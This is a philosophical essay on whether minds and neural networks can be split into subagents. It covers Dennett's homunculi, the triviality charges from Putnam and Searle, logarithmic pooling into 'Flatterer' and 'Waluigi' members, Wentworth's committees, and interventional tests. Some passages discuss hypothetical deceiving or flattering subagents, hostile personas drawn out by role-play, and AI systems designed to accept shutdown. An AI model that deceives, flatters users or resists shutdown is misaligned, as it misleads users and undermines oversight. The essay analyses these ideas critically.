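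One of her examples is temporal-difference learning, a theory of how animals learn to predict rewards. The learner has a prediction for each situation. When one situation leads to another, the learner adds the reward it has just received to its prediction for the new situation, and moves its old prediction part of the way towards that sum. Leaving out a discount for delay, the rule is:

new prediction = old prediction + rate × (reward + next prediction − old prediction)

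Suppose a dog always sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets food worth 1. Its predictions start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial, the food follows the tone, so the prediction at the tone rises to 0.5. The prediction at the light stays at 0, because the prediction at the tone was still 0 when the tone came on. On the second trial, the prediction at the tone is already 0.5, so the prediction at the light rises to 0.25. The food then raises the prediction at the tone to 0.75. The dog comes to expect food when it sees the light, even though food never comes directly after it.

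Figdor reports that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who worked on the theory in 1981, meant it to apply both to adaptive systems such as dogs and people and to the adaptive elements inside them. They suggested groups of neurons as possible elements. Twenty years later, Suri and Schultz built the model into an artificial network that simulated actual patterns of neural activity. If the theory is right at both levels, both a dog and a group of neurons in its brain predict food.

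Her other example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for quick choices between two options. In a typical experiment, students press one key if a blurred picture shows a face and another if it shows a house. On this model, a student keeps a running total of the evidence. The total drifts towards the right answer but also wobbles at random, and she responds when it reaches a threshold on either side. Let v be the strength of the drift and a the distance from the starting point to each threshold, and let the wobble have a standard size of 1. Then:

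chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time to decide = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With v = 1 and a = 0.5, the student is right 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units of time on average. If the experimenter asks her to be careful and she doubles a to 1, she is right 88% of the time but takes 0.76 units. A clearer picture, with v = 2 and a still at 1, raises her accuracy to 98% and cuts her average time to 0.48.

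Psychologists can look for this pattern in creatures unlike students. Figdor cites a 2014 experiment in which Dasgupta and colleagues used the model to examine whether a genetic flaw that also affects people changes how fruit flies make decisions. Nobody could know beforehand that the model would fit flies. The experiment attributes deciding to another whole animal, not to a part of one, so by itself it doesn't break the rule about homunculi, but it shows how a test for a part might work.

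Figdor compares such models with the physics of rotation. Nobody is puzzled by the claim that a ballerina and an atomic nucleus both rotate. She says this is because we know rotation from spinning tops and drills, and physicists have equations that determine whether a thing is rotating, whatever it is made of. She thinks psychologists can now meet both conditions. We know deciding from our own case, and a shared mathematical model can determine when it is right to say that something else decides. If a group of your neurons fits the model, we have the same kind of reason to say that it decides as we have to say that a nucleus rotates. A flow chart alone doesn't provide such a test, because it doesn't specify a pattern of behaviour to look for. An artificial neural network doesn't provide one either, because engineers use similar networks for jobs unrelated to psychology.

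### The functionalist's reply

A homuncular functionalist can reply that the neurons don't really decide. Dennett gave this reply in 2007 to Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, who consider it nonsense to apply psychological words to parts of a person. He said the parts have "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of a person's capacities. Figdor answers that this makes the theory impossible to refute. Whenever scientists found memory in a neural circuit, the functionalist could say it wasn't real memory. This is a fair complaint unless the functionalist has some independent test of whether a capacity is real.

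The functionalist can also reply that repeating a capacity in the parts doesn't explain it. If you decide because your neurons decide, we know no more about deciding than before. Figdor says that such an explanation is incomplete rather than circular, and that we can complete it by finding out how neurons decide. She adds that the functionalist's reply concedes her point, because it implies that the repetition would do no harm if we understood deciding better.

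Figdor's examples support her here, but they also help Dennett. The rule for predicting rewards needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and a running total with a threshold is just as easy to build. Even the least intelligent subagents in Dennett's account could do these jobs. Once a theorist has shown that some neurons work by such a rule, no undischarged homunculus remains in them, even if the whole dog follows the same rule. So the parts don't have to be simpler than the whole at every step, but someone does have to explain how each clever part works without relying on more unexplained intelligence. Figdor calls the demand for discharge idle, yet she too wants a mechanism at every level where a capacity appears. They still disagree about whether the neurons "decide" once we know the mechanism. Dennett's procedure lets us drop the word, but Figdor would keep it because explaining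 a capacity doesn't abolish it.

Figdor's claim that a model can fix where a capacity is present is less convincing. A speck of dust in a slow current between two walls drifts one way but jitters at random. The equations above also give its chance of reaching the downstream wall first and the average time it takes to reach either wall, yet the speck decides nothing. Anything that fits the equations for rotation is rotating, but a decision also has to be about something, such as whether a picture shows a face. Figdor could exclude the speck because it has no evidence to assess. That seems right, but the equations don't determine what counts as evidence, so she would be relying on something besides the model. Although failing to fit the model is a good reason to deny that some neurons decide, fitting it is a weaker reason to say that they do.

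### Neurons that compete

Dennett came to doubt the picture of cooperating parts that went with his rule. In his 2008 essay, he regretted two words he had used thirty years earlier, "committee" and "machine". A committee suggests parts that cooperate and report to one another, as the parts of a computer do. Every circuit in a computer gets all the power it needs, and a scheduler shares out processing time in an orderly queue. A neuron has to obtain energy and raw materials to stay alive, and Dennett now believed that neurons compete for these and that the winners are the ones that connect well and gain influence in their networks. He wrote that he had stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early". He had treated the neuron as the simplest homunculus, but now thought it was a small agent that theorists would have to divide again.

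He didn't think neurons were conscious. If they were, he remarked, then so was athlete's foot, a fungus with cells of the same broad type. He also distinguished neurons from cancer cells, which multiply regardless of the effect on the rest of the body.

In a 2013 talk at Oxford, *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, Dennett located the real robots inside the neuron, "down among the motor proteins", molecules that move things around in a cell. He compared the brain to a stock exchange, where traders who each want a profit together process a great deal of information. Gizmodo's *Is it time to move past the idea that our brain is like a computer?* quotes him from the same period describing the brain as "anarchy with some elements of democracy", in which a well-organised mind is an achievement. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, he still called the brain a computer, though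 one very different from a laptop.

The forum discussion *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* reproduces a passage in which Dennett cites, as part of his evidence, how readily brain cells take on new work. Michael Merzenich stitched a monkey's fingers together, and the areas of cortex that had represented them separately shrank, which freed cells for other uses. After the stitches came out, the areas soon returned to about their old size. Alvaro Pascual-Leone found that after a person spends eight weeks in a blindfold, their visual cortex starts adapting to the touch of Braille. Dennett asked how the neurons benefited from this. He answered that an idle neuron receives fewer of the chemicals called neuromodulators, then loses its receptors for them, and eventually dies.

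One participant in that discussion objected that the brain may just be balancing its load. The branches of a red-black tree, a structure programmers use to store data, stay roughly equal in length as if they were trying to, but the program only enforces simple local rules, none of which refers to branch length. Dennett's own account supports this objection, because every step from a neuron's idleness to its death is a chemical process, and anyone who knows the steps gains little by adding that the neuron wants a job.

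The blog Conscious Entities (2013) argues that Dennett mixed up two things that neurons do. Like any cell, a neuron takes in food and grows, but it contributes to thought by passing signals to other neurons. If neurons began to serve themselves, their growth would go out of control and produce a tumour. Dennett could answer that he linked the two activities, since a neuron gets its supplies by being useful to its network. But Conscious Entities also asks how a struggle among neurons could produce well-formed sentences. Competition alone doesn't explain that, just as competition among traders doesn't make a stock exchange work without rules for matching buyers with sellers.

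Even if Dennett was right about neurons, they don't break the rule that a part must be less clever than the person, because finding energy takes far less intelligence than understanding English. But they would be an exception to Lycan's expectation that descriptions in terms of purpose fit less well at each level down. A part that only picks the larger of two numbers has hardly any purposes, and the neurons that make it up would have more.

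### Whether the two hierarchies meet

Gessell and De Brigard think this change does more damage than Dennett recognised. They accept that neurons are much more than switches. Neurons signal to each other through direct links called gap junctions as well as across synapses, the usual junctions between them, and they release chemicals that affect whole circuits. A neuron also seems able to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett suggested that neurons predict their own inputs, and that we may need the intentional stance to describe what they do.

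Scientists would then have two descriptions that may not match. A psychologist working from the top down might divide memory into an encoder, which stores things, and a retriever, which finds them again. A neuroscientist working from the bottom up asks what a network of neurons predicts, and finds that it checks for some property P. Gessell and De Brigard see no reason to expect P to appear anywhere in the psychologist's description, because the properties a network tracks may not be the ones that matter to us. If the network becomes active during a memory test, the neuroscientist won't know whether to call this retrieval or a check for P.

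This is possible, but they don't describe a real network in which it happens. The same mismatch could also occur if neurons were simple switches rather than agents, since someone would still have to find out which neurons, if any, do the retriever's job. A part can also have its own agenda and still have a place in the chart. A postman may care only about his wages, but the post office's chart is correct about him if he delivers the letters. Likewise, checking for P could be how the network does the retriever's job. A neuroscientist could test this by stopping the network from responding to P. If people then stored new memories normally but could not recall them, the network that checks for P would also be the one that does the retriever's job.

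Competition is a bigger problem for decomposition when it changes which neurons do which job. After the monkey's fingers were joined, cells in its cortex did different work, so a chart that gave them fixed jobs would soon have been wrong. A decomposition of a brain may hold only for a while and under certain conditions. In *Remembering Dan*, a memoir of Dennett, De Brigard later made the stronger claim that treating neurons as agents threatens the possibility of hierarchical decomposition. The 2018 argument doesn't establish that much, but it gives theorists good reason not to assume that a chart drawn from the top down will match the parts others find from the bottom up.

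### What a clever part leaves unexplained

The claim that a network contains a subagent can be true even if the subagent would have to be clever. Suppose a company runs a chatbot and installs a second, equally capable language model to read every request and block the dangerous ones. The second model is a clever homunculus that really exists. If a user asks why the chatbot refused his question about fertiliser, "the second model blocked it" is a true and useful answer, and an engineer could confirm it by switching that model off. But this answer doesn't explain how a language model can tell a dangerous question from a harmless one, because the second model has to tell them apart too.

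The same check works for parts that nobody installed. Anyone who proposes a subagent should say what it is meant to explain and list the abilities it would share with the whole. For instance, a subagent that deceives users would have to know the truth, judge what the user will believe, and write plausible English. If it exists and was active on Tuesday but not on Monday, it could explain why the model gave a false answer only on Tuesday. The three abilities would still need explaining, which may be easier if the subagent is small enough to study.

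## Why some division into subagents can always be found

People who say that a network contains a Flatterer usually argue that the network replies as it would if two agents shared control of it. They argue from behaviour because nobody installs a Flatterer, whereas a company that installs a second model to screen requests knows that the second model exists. The triviality charge is an objection to this kind of argument from behaviour.

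A division into subagents specifies a kind of member, such as agents with goals, and a rule for combining them, such as a vote. The division is trivially available if, for every way a system could behave, some set of members of that kind would produce that behaviour under that rule. In that case, we learn nothing about a system from being told that it consists of such members, because no behaviour could have counted against the claim. Several different sets of members may also produce the same behaviour, so observing it can't show which set is the right one. The charge of triviality doesn't apply to a claim that fully describes the members before anyone looks at the behaviour, because that claim could turn out to be false.

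### Rocks and walls that run programs

Philosophers first argued this way about computer programs. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which state follows which. As Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Putnam requires only that the rock's physical states can be mapped to the automaton's states so that, during the period in question, each physical state causes the next and the automaton moves between the corresponding states.

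Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. The molecules in a rock never stop moving, so over four seconds the rock passes through four different physical states, which we can number 1 to 4. If A stands for "1 or 3" and B for "2 or 4", the rock goes from A to B to A to B. Each state causes the next, so by this standard the rock runs the automaton. With a different mapping, the same four seconds would count as a run of some other automaton.

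A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, shows the trick more plainly with a list of whole numbers. If we match 1 to the first step of a computation, 2 to the second, and so on, the list "implements" any computation. But everything specific to the computation is in the mapping, which is just a list of the computation's steps.

In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably block this result, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states.

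Chalmers worked out a definition of this kind. He requires an object's transitions between states to be reliable and to mirror all the automaton's possible transitions, including those that never occur. Suppose Block's Coke machine receives two nickels and then a dime one afternoon. We can map a rock's states that afternoon onto the states the machine went through. But if the second coin had been a dime, the machine would have given a Coke and a nickel in change, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that.

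Chalmers also thought that simple automata were the wrong model for a mind. He preferred automata whose overall state is a combination of the states of many parts. Ten parts with two states each have 1,024 combinations, and each combination must lead to the right next one. He concluded that a physical system must satisfy "a very strong constraint" to run a given automaton of this kind.

This is a good answer to Putnam, but it depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. If we only have a record of what a system did with the inputs it happened to receive, we can still map a rock onto that record. Transcripts from a language model are a record of this sort, so no number of them can meet Chalmers's condition by themselves.

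A stricter definition doesn't answer Searle's further argument, which is aimed at Dennett's procedure. Searle imagines a computer that multiplies six by eight. The top homunculus knows how to multiply. A stupider one, who can only add, replaces him by adding six to itself seven times. Below the adder are some who can only convert numbers to binary, then others who can only operate on binary symbols, and at the bottom a crowd who know only "zero one, zero one". Dennett would say that switches can do the bottom jobs, so no homunculus is left. Searle replies that nothing in the physics of a switch makes one of its positions a zero. Somebody has to interpret it that way, so one homunculus always remains outside the hierarchy, however far the theorist divides. The user fills this role for an ordinary computer, but a brain has no user.

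Margolis raised much the same difficulty about adders, and the same answer applies: the switches work without anyone interpreting them, though dividing the adder further won't settle what their states are about. This limitation matters more for subagents than for adders, because having a goal means aiming at something in particular. Searle points out that we could also describe a nail as using the impact of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far to travel. That description would fit every nail without improving our understanding of hammering.

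### Any distribution is a pool of others

Claims about subagents in neural networks face a mathematical version of the charge. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the view that an agent predicts, and so favours, the outcomes it tries to bring about. They combine agents by logarithmic pooling. To pool several distributions, you multiply them together, each raised to a weight, and rescale the result so that it sums to one:

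P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here o is an outcome, the weights β sum to one, and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With two members of equal weight, the formula multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results.

Suppose a user asks a model what it thinks of his poem. The model praises the poem with probability 0.5, suggests changes with probability 0.3, and changes the subject with probability 0.2. Call this distribution P. A theorist proposes that the behaviour comes from two subagents whose preferences pool to P. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution over finitely many outcomes that gives each one a nonzero probability is a logarithmic pool of any number of distributions from two up, all different from one another and from the original. The theorist can also choose the weights, as long as at least two are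 above zero. A language model meets the condition because the usual formula in its last layer never gives any piece of text a probability of exactly zero.

The proof shows how to construct a division. With two equally weighted members, the first can be chosen freely, say (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). To find the second, we square each probability in P, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and divide by the first member's probabilities to get 0.95, 0.285 and 0.095. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the second member, (0.714, 0.214, 0.071). Multiplying the two members cancels out the first and leaves a multiple of the square of P, so taking the square root and rescaling always gives P.

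The chosen member cancels out, so it could have been anything without changing the model's behaviour. For example, the pair (0.417, 0.5, 0.083) and (0.476, 0.143, 0.381) also pools to P. In the first pair, one member mostly favours praising the poem and the other favours changing the subject. In this pair, one favours suggesting changes, and the other splits most of its probability between praise and changing the subject. If the chosen member is a Flatterer that almost always praises, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the recipe gives a partner that hardly ever does, (0.019, 0.679, 0.302).

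Such a division is easy to find because pooling is averaging on a logarithmic scale, and any number is the average of infinitely many pairs. For example, 5 is the average of 4 and 6, and also of −90 and 100. Before the recipe fixes the rest, a theorist can freely choose two numbers if there are three outcomes, and 49,999 if there are 50,000 possible next pieces of text.

Lee and colleagues prove a second theorem that gives the theorist even more freedom. The theorist can choose some members in advance, perhaps a Flatterer and a Deceiver, and give them weights. Further members then exist that bring the pool back to P. A theorist could therefore "find" a Deceiver in any model, including one that has never deceived anybody.

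These factors also do badly on Cummins's measures of how interesting an analysis is. Each factor is a distribution over the same outcomes as the whole, so it is neither simpler than the whole nor different in kind. The organisation is the same for every system: multiplication and rescaling. And the theorist must already know P to work out the last factor, just as the mapping from whole numbers must already contain the steps of the computation.

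Some networks compute their output by adding scores from separate parts, as when engineers combine several trained models into one. Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the output of such a network is a pool of its parts' contributions. An engineer can identify these parts and remove one, but the theorem also applies to networks without such parts.

### Requiring every member to gain

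Lee and colleagues don't count just any pool as a stable composite agent. They are most interested in pools from which every member gains. They measure how good an outcome is for a member by the logarithm of the probability that the member gives it, because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. A member's welfare gap is its average welfare under the pool minus its average welfare under its own distribution:

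gap = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

For the member (0.714, 0.214, 0.071), the first sum is 0.5 × log 0.714 + 0.3 × log 0.214 + 0.2 × log 0.071, or about −1.16. The second sum is about −0.76, so the gap is −0.40. Its partner's gap is −0.11. Both members lose by joining, so this pair fails the condition. The other pairs that pool to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) fail too, including a mild one in which both members are close to P:

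| First member | Second member | Welfare gaps |
|---|---|---|
| (0.714, 0.214, 0.071) | (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) | −0.40 and −0.11 |
| (0.417, 0.5, 0.083) | (0.476, 0.143, 0.381) | −0.22 and −0.15 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.019, 0.679, 0.302) | −2.20 and −1.63 |
| (0.55, 0.27, 0.18) | (0.45, 0.33, 0.22) | −0.04 and +0.02 |

Lee and colleagues construct members who all gain from pooling by giving them a shared favourite and different side interests. For example, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) pool to about (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), and each member gains 0.04. Pooling raises the probability of the shared favourite and lowers the probability each member gives its own side interest.

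Lee and colleagues show that the gap equals the member's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, minus the pool's entropy, minus a term that is never negative. A member can therefore gain only if its entropy is higher than the pool's. A system that gives three outcomes equal chances has the highest possible entropy, so no member can gain in any division of it.

With only two outcomes, two members with different preferences can't both gain from pooling. Suppose one member would accept a request with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.9. With equal weights, the pool accepts with probability 0.79, since the pooled probability always lies between the members' own. Both members prefer accepting. The first gains 0.08 because the pool accepts more often than it would alone, and the second loses 0.25 because the pool accepts less often than it would alone. If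 one member preferred accepting and the other refusing, both would lose.

However, whether a division is accepted can depend on how finely the theorist lists the outcomes. In the example where both members gain, suppose the second and third outcomes are merged into one. Both members then give (0.90, 0.10), so their pool is also (0.90, 0.10), but the system still gives (0.94, 0.06). A theorist who listed two outcomes would therefore reject the division that a theorist who listed three accepted, even though the system is the same.

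How far the theorist divides the agent also matters. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where everyone gains, one member can be split into two so that the pool stays exactly the same but one of the new members loses. Dennett's homunculi were supposed to be divided repeatedly. If a set of members is a real composite agent only when they all gain, the next division can mean that it no longer counts as one, even though the system hasn't changed.

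The paper also uses logarithmic pooling for a reason connected with this condition. The obvious alternative is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves and amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide. The paper proves that no group of different members can all gain from linear pooling. But linear pooling doesn't protect against the triviality charge, since (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) average to our P, as do many other pairs.

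### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their framework to the "Waluigi effect", named after the spiteful counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. People have reported that after training gives a language model some good quality, such as helpfulness, users can sometimes bring out the opposite more easily than before, often by role-play. One explanation is that training a friendly persona also creates a hostile one. (A persona is a stable character or manner of response that a model can take on.)

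In the theorem, Luigi is a member that favours the good behaviour. The theorem compares members' preferences outcome by outcome, giving more importance to outcomes that are likely under P. A Waluigi is any member whose preferences oppose Luigi's on balance. If training increases Luigi's weight but hardly changes the model's overall behaviour, either members on his side must lose weight or members opposed to him must gain it, to offset his extra influence.

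Suppose Luigi's weight rises by 0.10, his preferences have strength 1, Waluigi opposes them with strength 0.5, and the output can shift by at most 0.04. If we ignore small corrections and nobody on Luigi's side loses weight, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.5 = 0.12. Since the weights must sum to one, the combined increase of at least 0.22 has to come from members that are neutral towards Luigi.

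Lee and colleagues also state a special case in which Waluigi is Luigi's only opponent and none of the others, including neutral members, loses weight. They conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise. But this case can't occur, because if Luigi's weight rises and only Waluigi's can fall, Waluigi's must fall. This problem doesn't affect the general inequality, which is less surprising than its name suggests. It amounts to saying that if you push harder in one direction and hardly move, something else must be pushing back or have stopped helping.

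The paper also proves that, for small changes within the same budget, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This would be useful to know if a model had a Waluigi, but whether it has one, in the paper's sense, depends on how the model is divided. The first and last pairs in the table both pool to P, so they describe the same model. The members of the first pair are opponents, so if either is Luigi, the other is a Waluigi. The members of the last pair are on the same side by the same measure, so neither is a Waluigi.

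Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and say that its components need not be interpretable to people or match any circuit or persona inside a trained model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for parts of the mathematical description. The theorems would apply to a hostile persona found in a network by other means, but they can't be evidence that one exists.

### Committees that must agree

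The charge doesn't depend on probabilities. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) starts from an agent's choices between options. Economists and philosophers often describe these choices with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that the agent always prefers the higher-numbered option. Wentworth considers someone whose preferences don't seem to fit this description. She likes pepperoni or mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings best of all. Between pepperoni and mushroom, she keeps whichever she has. Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference, since an indifferent person would happily swap back and forth for free.

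Her preferences are incomplete, because she ranks neither pepperoni nor mushroom above the other. Wentworth shows that a committee of two would choose as she does. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Each can veto any trade that makes things worse for it. Both accept a swap from cheese to anything else. If the pizza has only mushrooms, the pepperoni lover wants to swap it for a pepperoni pizza, but the mushroom lover vetoes the trade.

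Any agent whose preferences never go round in a circle has exactly the same preferences as some committee that requires unanimous agreement. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the preferences' "order dimension", which is two for the pizza lover. You can picture each member as a dimension in a drawing, where the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high in every dimension and higher in at least one.

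The order dimension fixes how many members are needed, but not what each member prefers. Suppose an agent has no preference among three options, X, Y and Z, and always keeps what it has. Two members are enough if they rank the options in opposite orders. The six possible rankings form three such pairs: XYZ with ZYX, XZY with YZX, and YXZ with ZXY. All three pairs refuse every trade. The members' first choices are X and Z in the first pair but Y and Z in the third, and we couldn't tell from anything the agent does which pair it contains. An agent with no internal conflict that couldn't be bothered to trade would also behave the same way.

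Preferences can also depend on how the agent got where it is. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston if he has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two different states, and does the same wherever the agent's history affects its later preferences. This is a sensible way to describe a system with memory, but it gives the theorist another free choice. Someone who counted every visit to a place as a new state could remove every circle, because an agent that paid to go round and round would never return to the same state. Every agent would then meet the requirement that preferences not be circular, which is the only requirement that could have ruled out describing an agent as a committee.

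A reader who tried further examples commented that the unanimity requirement, rather than the subagents, seemed to produce all the results. Wentworth largely agreed, though he noted that other arrangements, such as markets, can behave like unanimous committees without looking like them. Changing the decision rule shows that the comment is right. Suppose three members rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, and decide by majority. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the committee would pay for a series of swaps that returned it to the option it started with. We can therefore predict almost nothing about an agent's choices from the claim that it consists of subagents, unless we also know how they reach decisions.

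Another reader worried that people who believe in subagents mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. Wentworth accepted that behaving like a committee differs from containing one, but conjectured that the two go together. He argued that if a creature is built from subagents, a random change to one of them still leaves a committee that doesn't waste resources, whereas most changes to a creature that only behaves like a committee will spoil the behaviour. Good committees should therefore evolve more easily when they are made of real subagents. This may be true, but we would have to look inside the creature to find out. In Wentworth's other main example, a financial market, we know that the members exist because we can meet the traders.

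### A committee that becomes one agent

Wentworth later changed his mind about what such committees would do. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members have a reason to make a deal that ends the committee. They credit the idea to Nate Soares and illustrate it with two people who must share a pizza and who give the toppings these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
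|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. So John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by agreeing in advance to drop some vetoes. Suppose they expect 20 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy and 40 to go from anchovy to pepperoni. John agrees to allow all the swaps to anchovy, and a coin toss when they sign the contract decides whether David must allow the swaps to pepperoni. On average, 20 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, which in effect turns 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. John loses 1 unit of utility on each swap to anchovy and gains 2 on each swap to pepperoni, while David gains 2 and loses 1, so on average each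 ends up 20 better off.

If both men drop these vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and chooses like a single agent with a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell predict that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them in this way, either by contracts among their members or by committing in advance. Unlike the claim that some committee fits, this prediction could turn out to be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell describe the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous. It assumes, for instance, that the members have the same beliefs about which offers are coming and don't fall out while bargaining.

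The gain requires one option to be better than another and a third, here anchovy, to be unranked against both. The pizza lover of the first post doesn't meet this condition, because she leaves only pepperoni and mushroom unranked. By the standard of the second post, she already counts as a single agent who gives those two toppings the same utility and needs some small incentive to swap. The same is true of the agent with three unranked options, so neither example needs a committee, though both seemed to.

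Wentworth and Lorell returned to the subject because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that would let people shut them down. The proposal may not work if such preferences tend to become complete. Thornley had already argued, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent with the pair's preferences could then swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni without ranking anchovy against either. If it started with pepperoni and swapped it for anchovy, it would refuse to go on to mushroom. On this view, the losses in the pizza example come from the vetoes, and a single agent with no preference between two things has no members who could veto a swap. The objection seems right about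 such an agent, but two people with real vetoes still have a reason to sign a contract. Whether an agent will complete its preferences therefore depends partly on whether it really has members, which we can't determine from its incomplete preferences.

### Constraints that could answer the charge

In each case, the theorist chose something after seeing the behaviour: a mapping for the rock, a partner for the Flatterer, rankings for the committee. The charge weakens as theorists give up such choices.

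One way to give them up is to fix the members before applying them to new situations. Suppose a new question can change the weights of the first pair in the table but not the members themselves. Then the probability that the model suggests changes can't exceed about 0.32, whatever the weights. If another user asks about his poem and the model suggests changes 60% of the time, the theorist was wrong about the pair. The restriction gets tighter as the number of outcomes grows, because a handful of weights can't reproduce arbitrary probabilities for 50,000 pieces of text. It disappears if the theorist may add another member whenever a prediction fails.

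Chalmers's condition suggests testing a division against more than the behaviour that happens to occur. If a division assigns its subagents to particular parts of a network, it implies what would happen if someone changed one of those parts, and researchers can check by making the change. This is a stronger test than observation alone, but a match is still easy to find if the theorist can use any mapping, however complicated, between the subagents and the network.

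The mapping itself therefore needs a limit. The forum post about whole numbers compares the problem with reductions in the theory of computation, which translate one problem into another. A reduction is informative only if the translation is much easier than the problem, since otherwise the translation could include solving the problem and writing down the answer. By the same standard, a division into subagents should be shorter to state than the behaviour it accounts for. The Flatterer's partner fails this test badly, because it can be specified only by taking everything the model does and dividing the Flatterer out.

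## Testing whether the proposed parts exist in a trained network

Biologists test claims about organs and cells much as researchers could test for a Flatterer by suppressing its activations. They might stop a frog's heart to see whether its blood still circulates. Philosophers of science have tried to state exactly what such experiments have to show before we can conclude that something is a working part.

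### Changing the part and engaging the capacity

The best-known answer is "mutual manipulability", a test the philosopher Carl Craver proposed in 2007. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) summarise it, a part of a system contributes to a capacity if changing the part changes the capacity, and engaging the capacity changes the part. The heart meets both conditions for circulation. Stopping the heart stops the circulation, and the heart beats faster when an animal runs and its blood has to circulate faster.

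Both conditions are necessary. Cutting off a person's oxygen stops her from doing sums, but doing sums hardly changes her breathing, so her lungs aren't part of her capacity for arithmetic. She may also frown whenever a sum is hard, but she could still do the sum if someone stopped her from frowning, so the frowning isn't part of that capacity either.

The main objection is that the test relies on a notion of change that doesn't suit wholes and their parts. Craver took that notion from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if someone could change Y by changing X and in no other way. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that this condition causes trouble when X is a whole and Y is one of its parts. Faster circulation consists partly in a faster heartbeat, so nobody can speed up the circulation first and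 then see whether the heart speeds up too. If the test requires changing the whole without also directly changing the part, nothing can pass it, and by its standard no mechanism has any parts. If the test allows changing both together, being a part of something becomes a way of causing it.

Philosophers call interventions of the second sort "fat-handed". According to *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, they also leave it unclear which parts belong to the mechanism, since so much changes at once. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) replies that the critics confuse what it means for something to be part of a mechanism with how an experiment can show that it is part of one.

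In a neural network, researchers can avoid much of this difficulty because the input and output are separate from the activations in between. They can change the input and see whether the part's activations change, then change those activations and see whether the output changes. Both are ordinary cases of cause and effect. But almost any change to the input alters activations throughout the network, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with flattery. Researchers therefore need pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible, such as the same poem with and without a remark that the user is hoping for praise.

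A test of the division into a Flatterer and a Critic could go as follows:

1. State what each part does, and how the output should change if someone changes the part.
2. Use one set of inputs to choose the activations that make up each part, and then keep to that choice.
3. Check that the Flatterer's activations differ between inputs that invite flattery and similar inputs that don't.
4. Remove each part, and remove random parts of the same size for comparison.
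5. Take a part's activations from a run on one input, put them into a run on another, and check that the output changes as the division implies.
6. Repeat the test on inputs that played no role in choosing the parts, and repeat the whole search on an untrained network.

Researchers have found that some versions of this test succeed even on an untrained network, which contains no Flatterer.

### Removing a part

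Suppose a network gets 90% of questions right on each of two tasks. Task X is to tell whether a user wants praise, and task Y is to spot mistakes in the user's arithmetic. Researchers remove part A by setting its activations to zero, and measure the scores again. They then do the same with part B and with random parts of equal size. The numbers here are invented:

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
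| Nothing removed | 90% | 90% |
| Part A removed | 30% | 86% |
| Part B removed | 86% | 30% |
| Random part removed | about 60% | about 60% |

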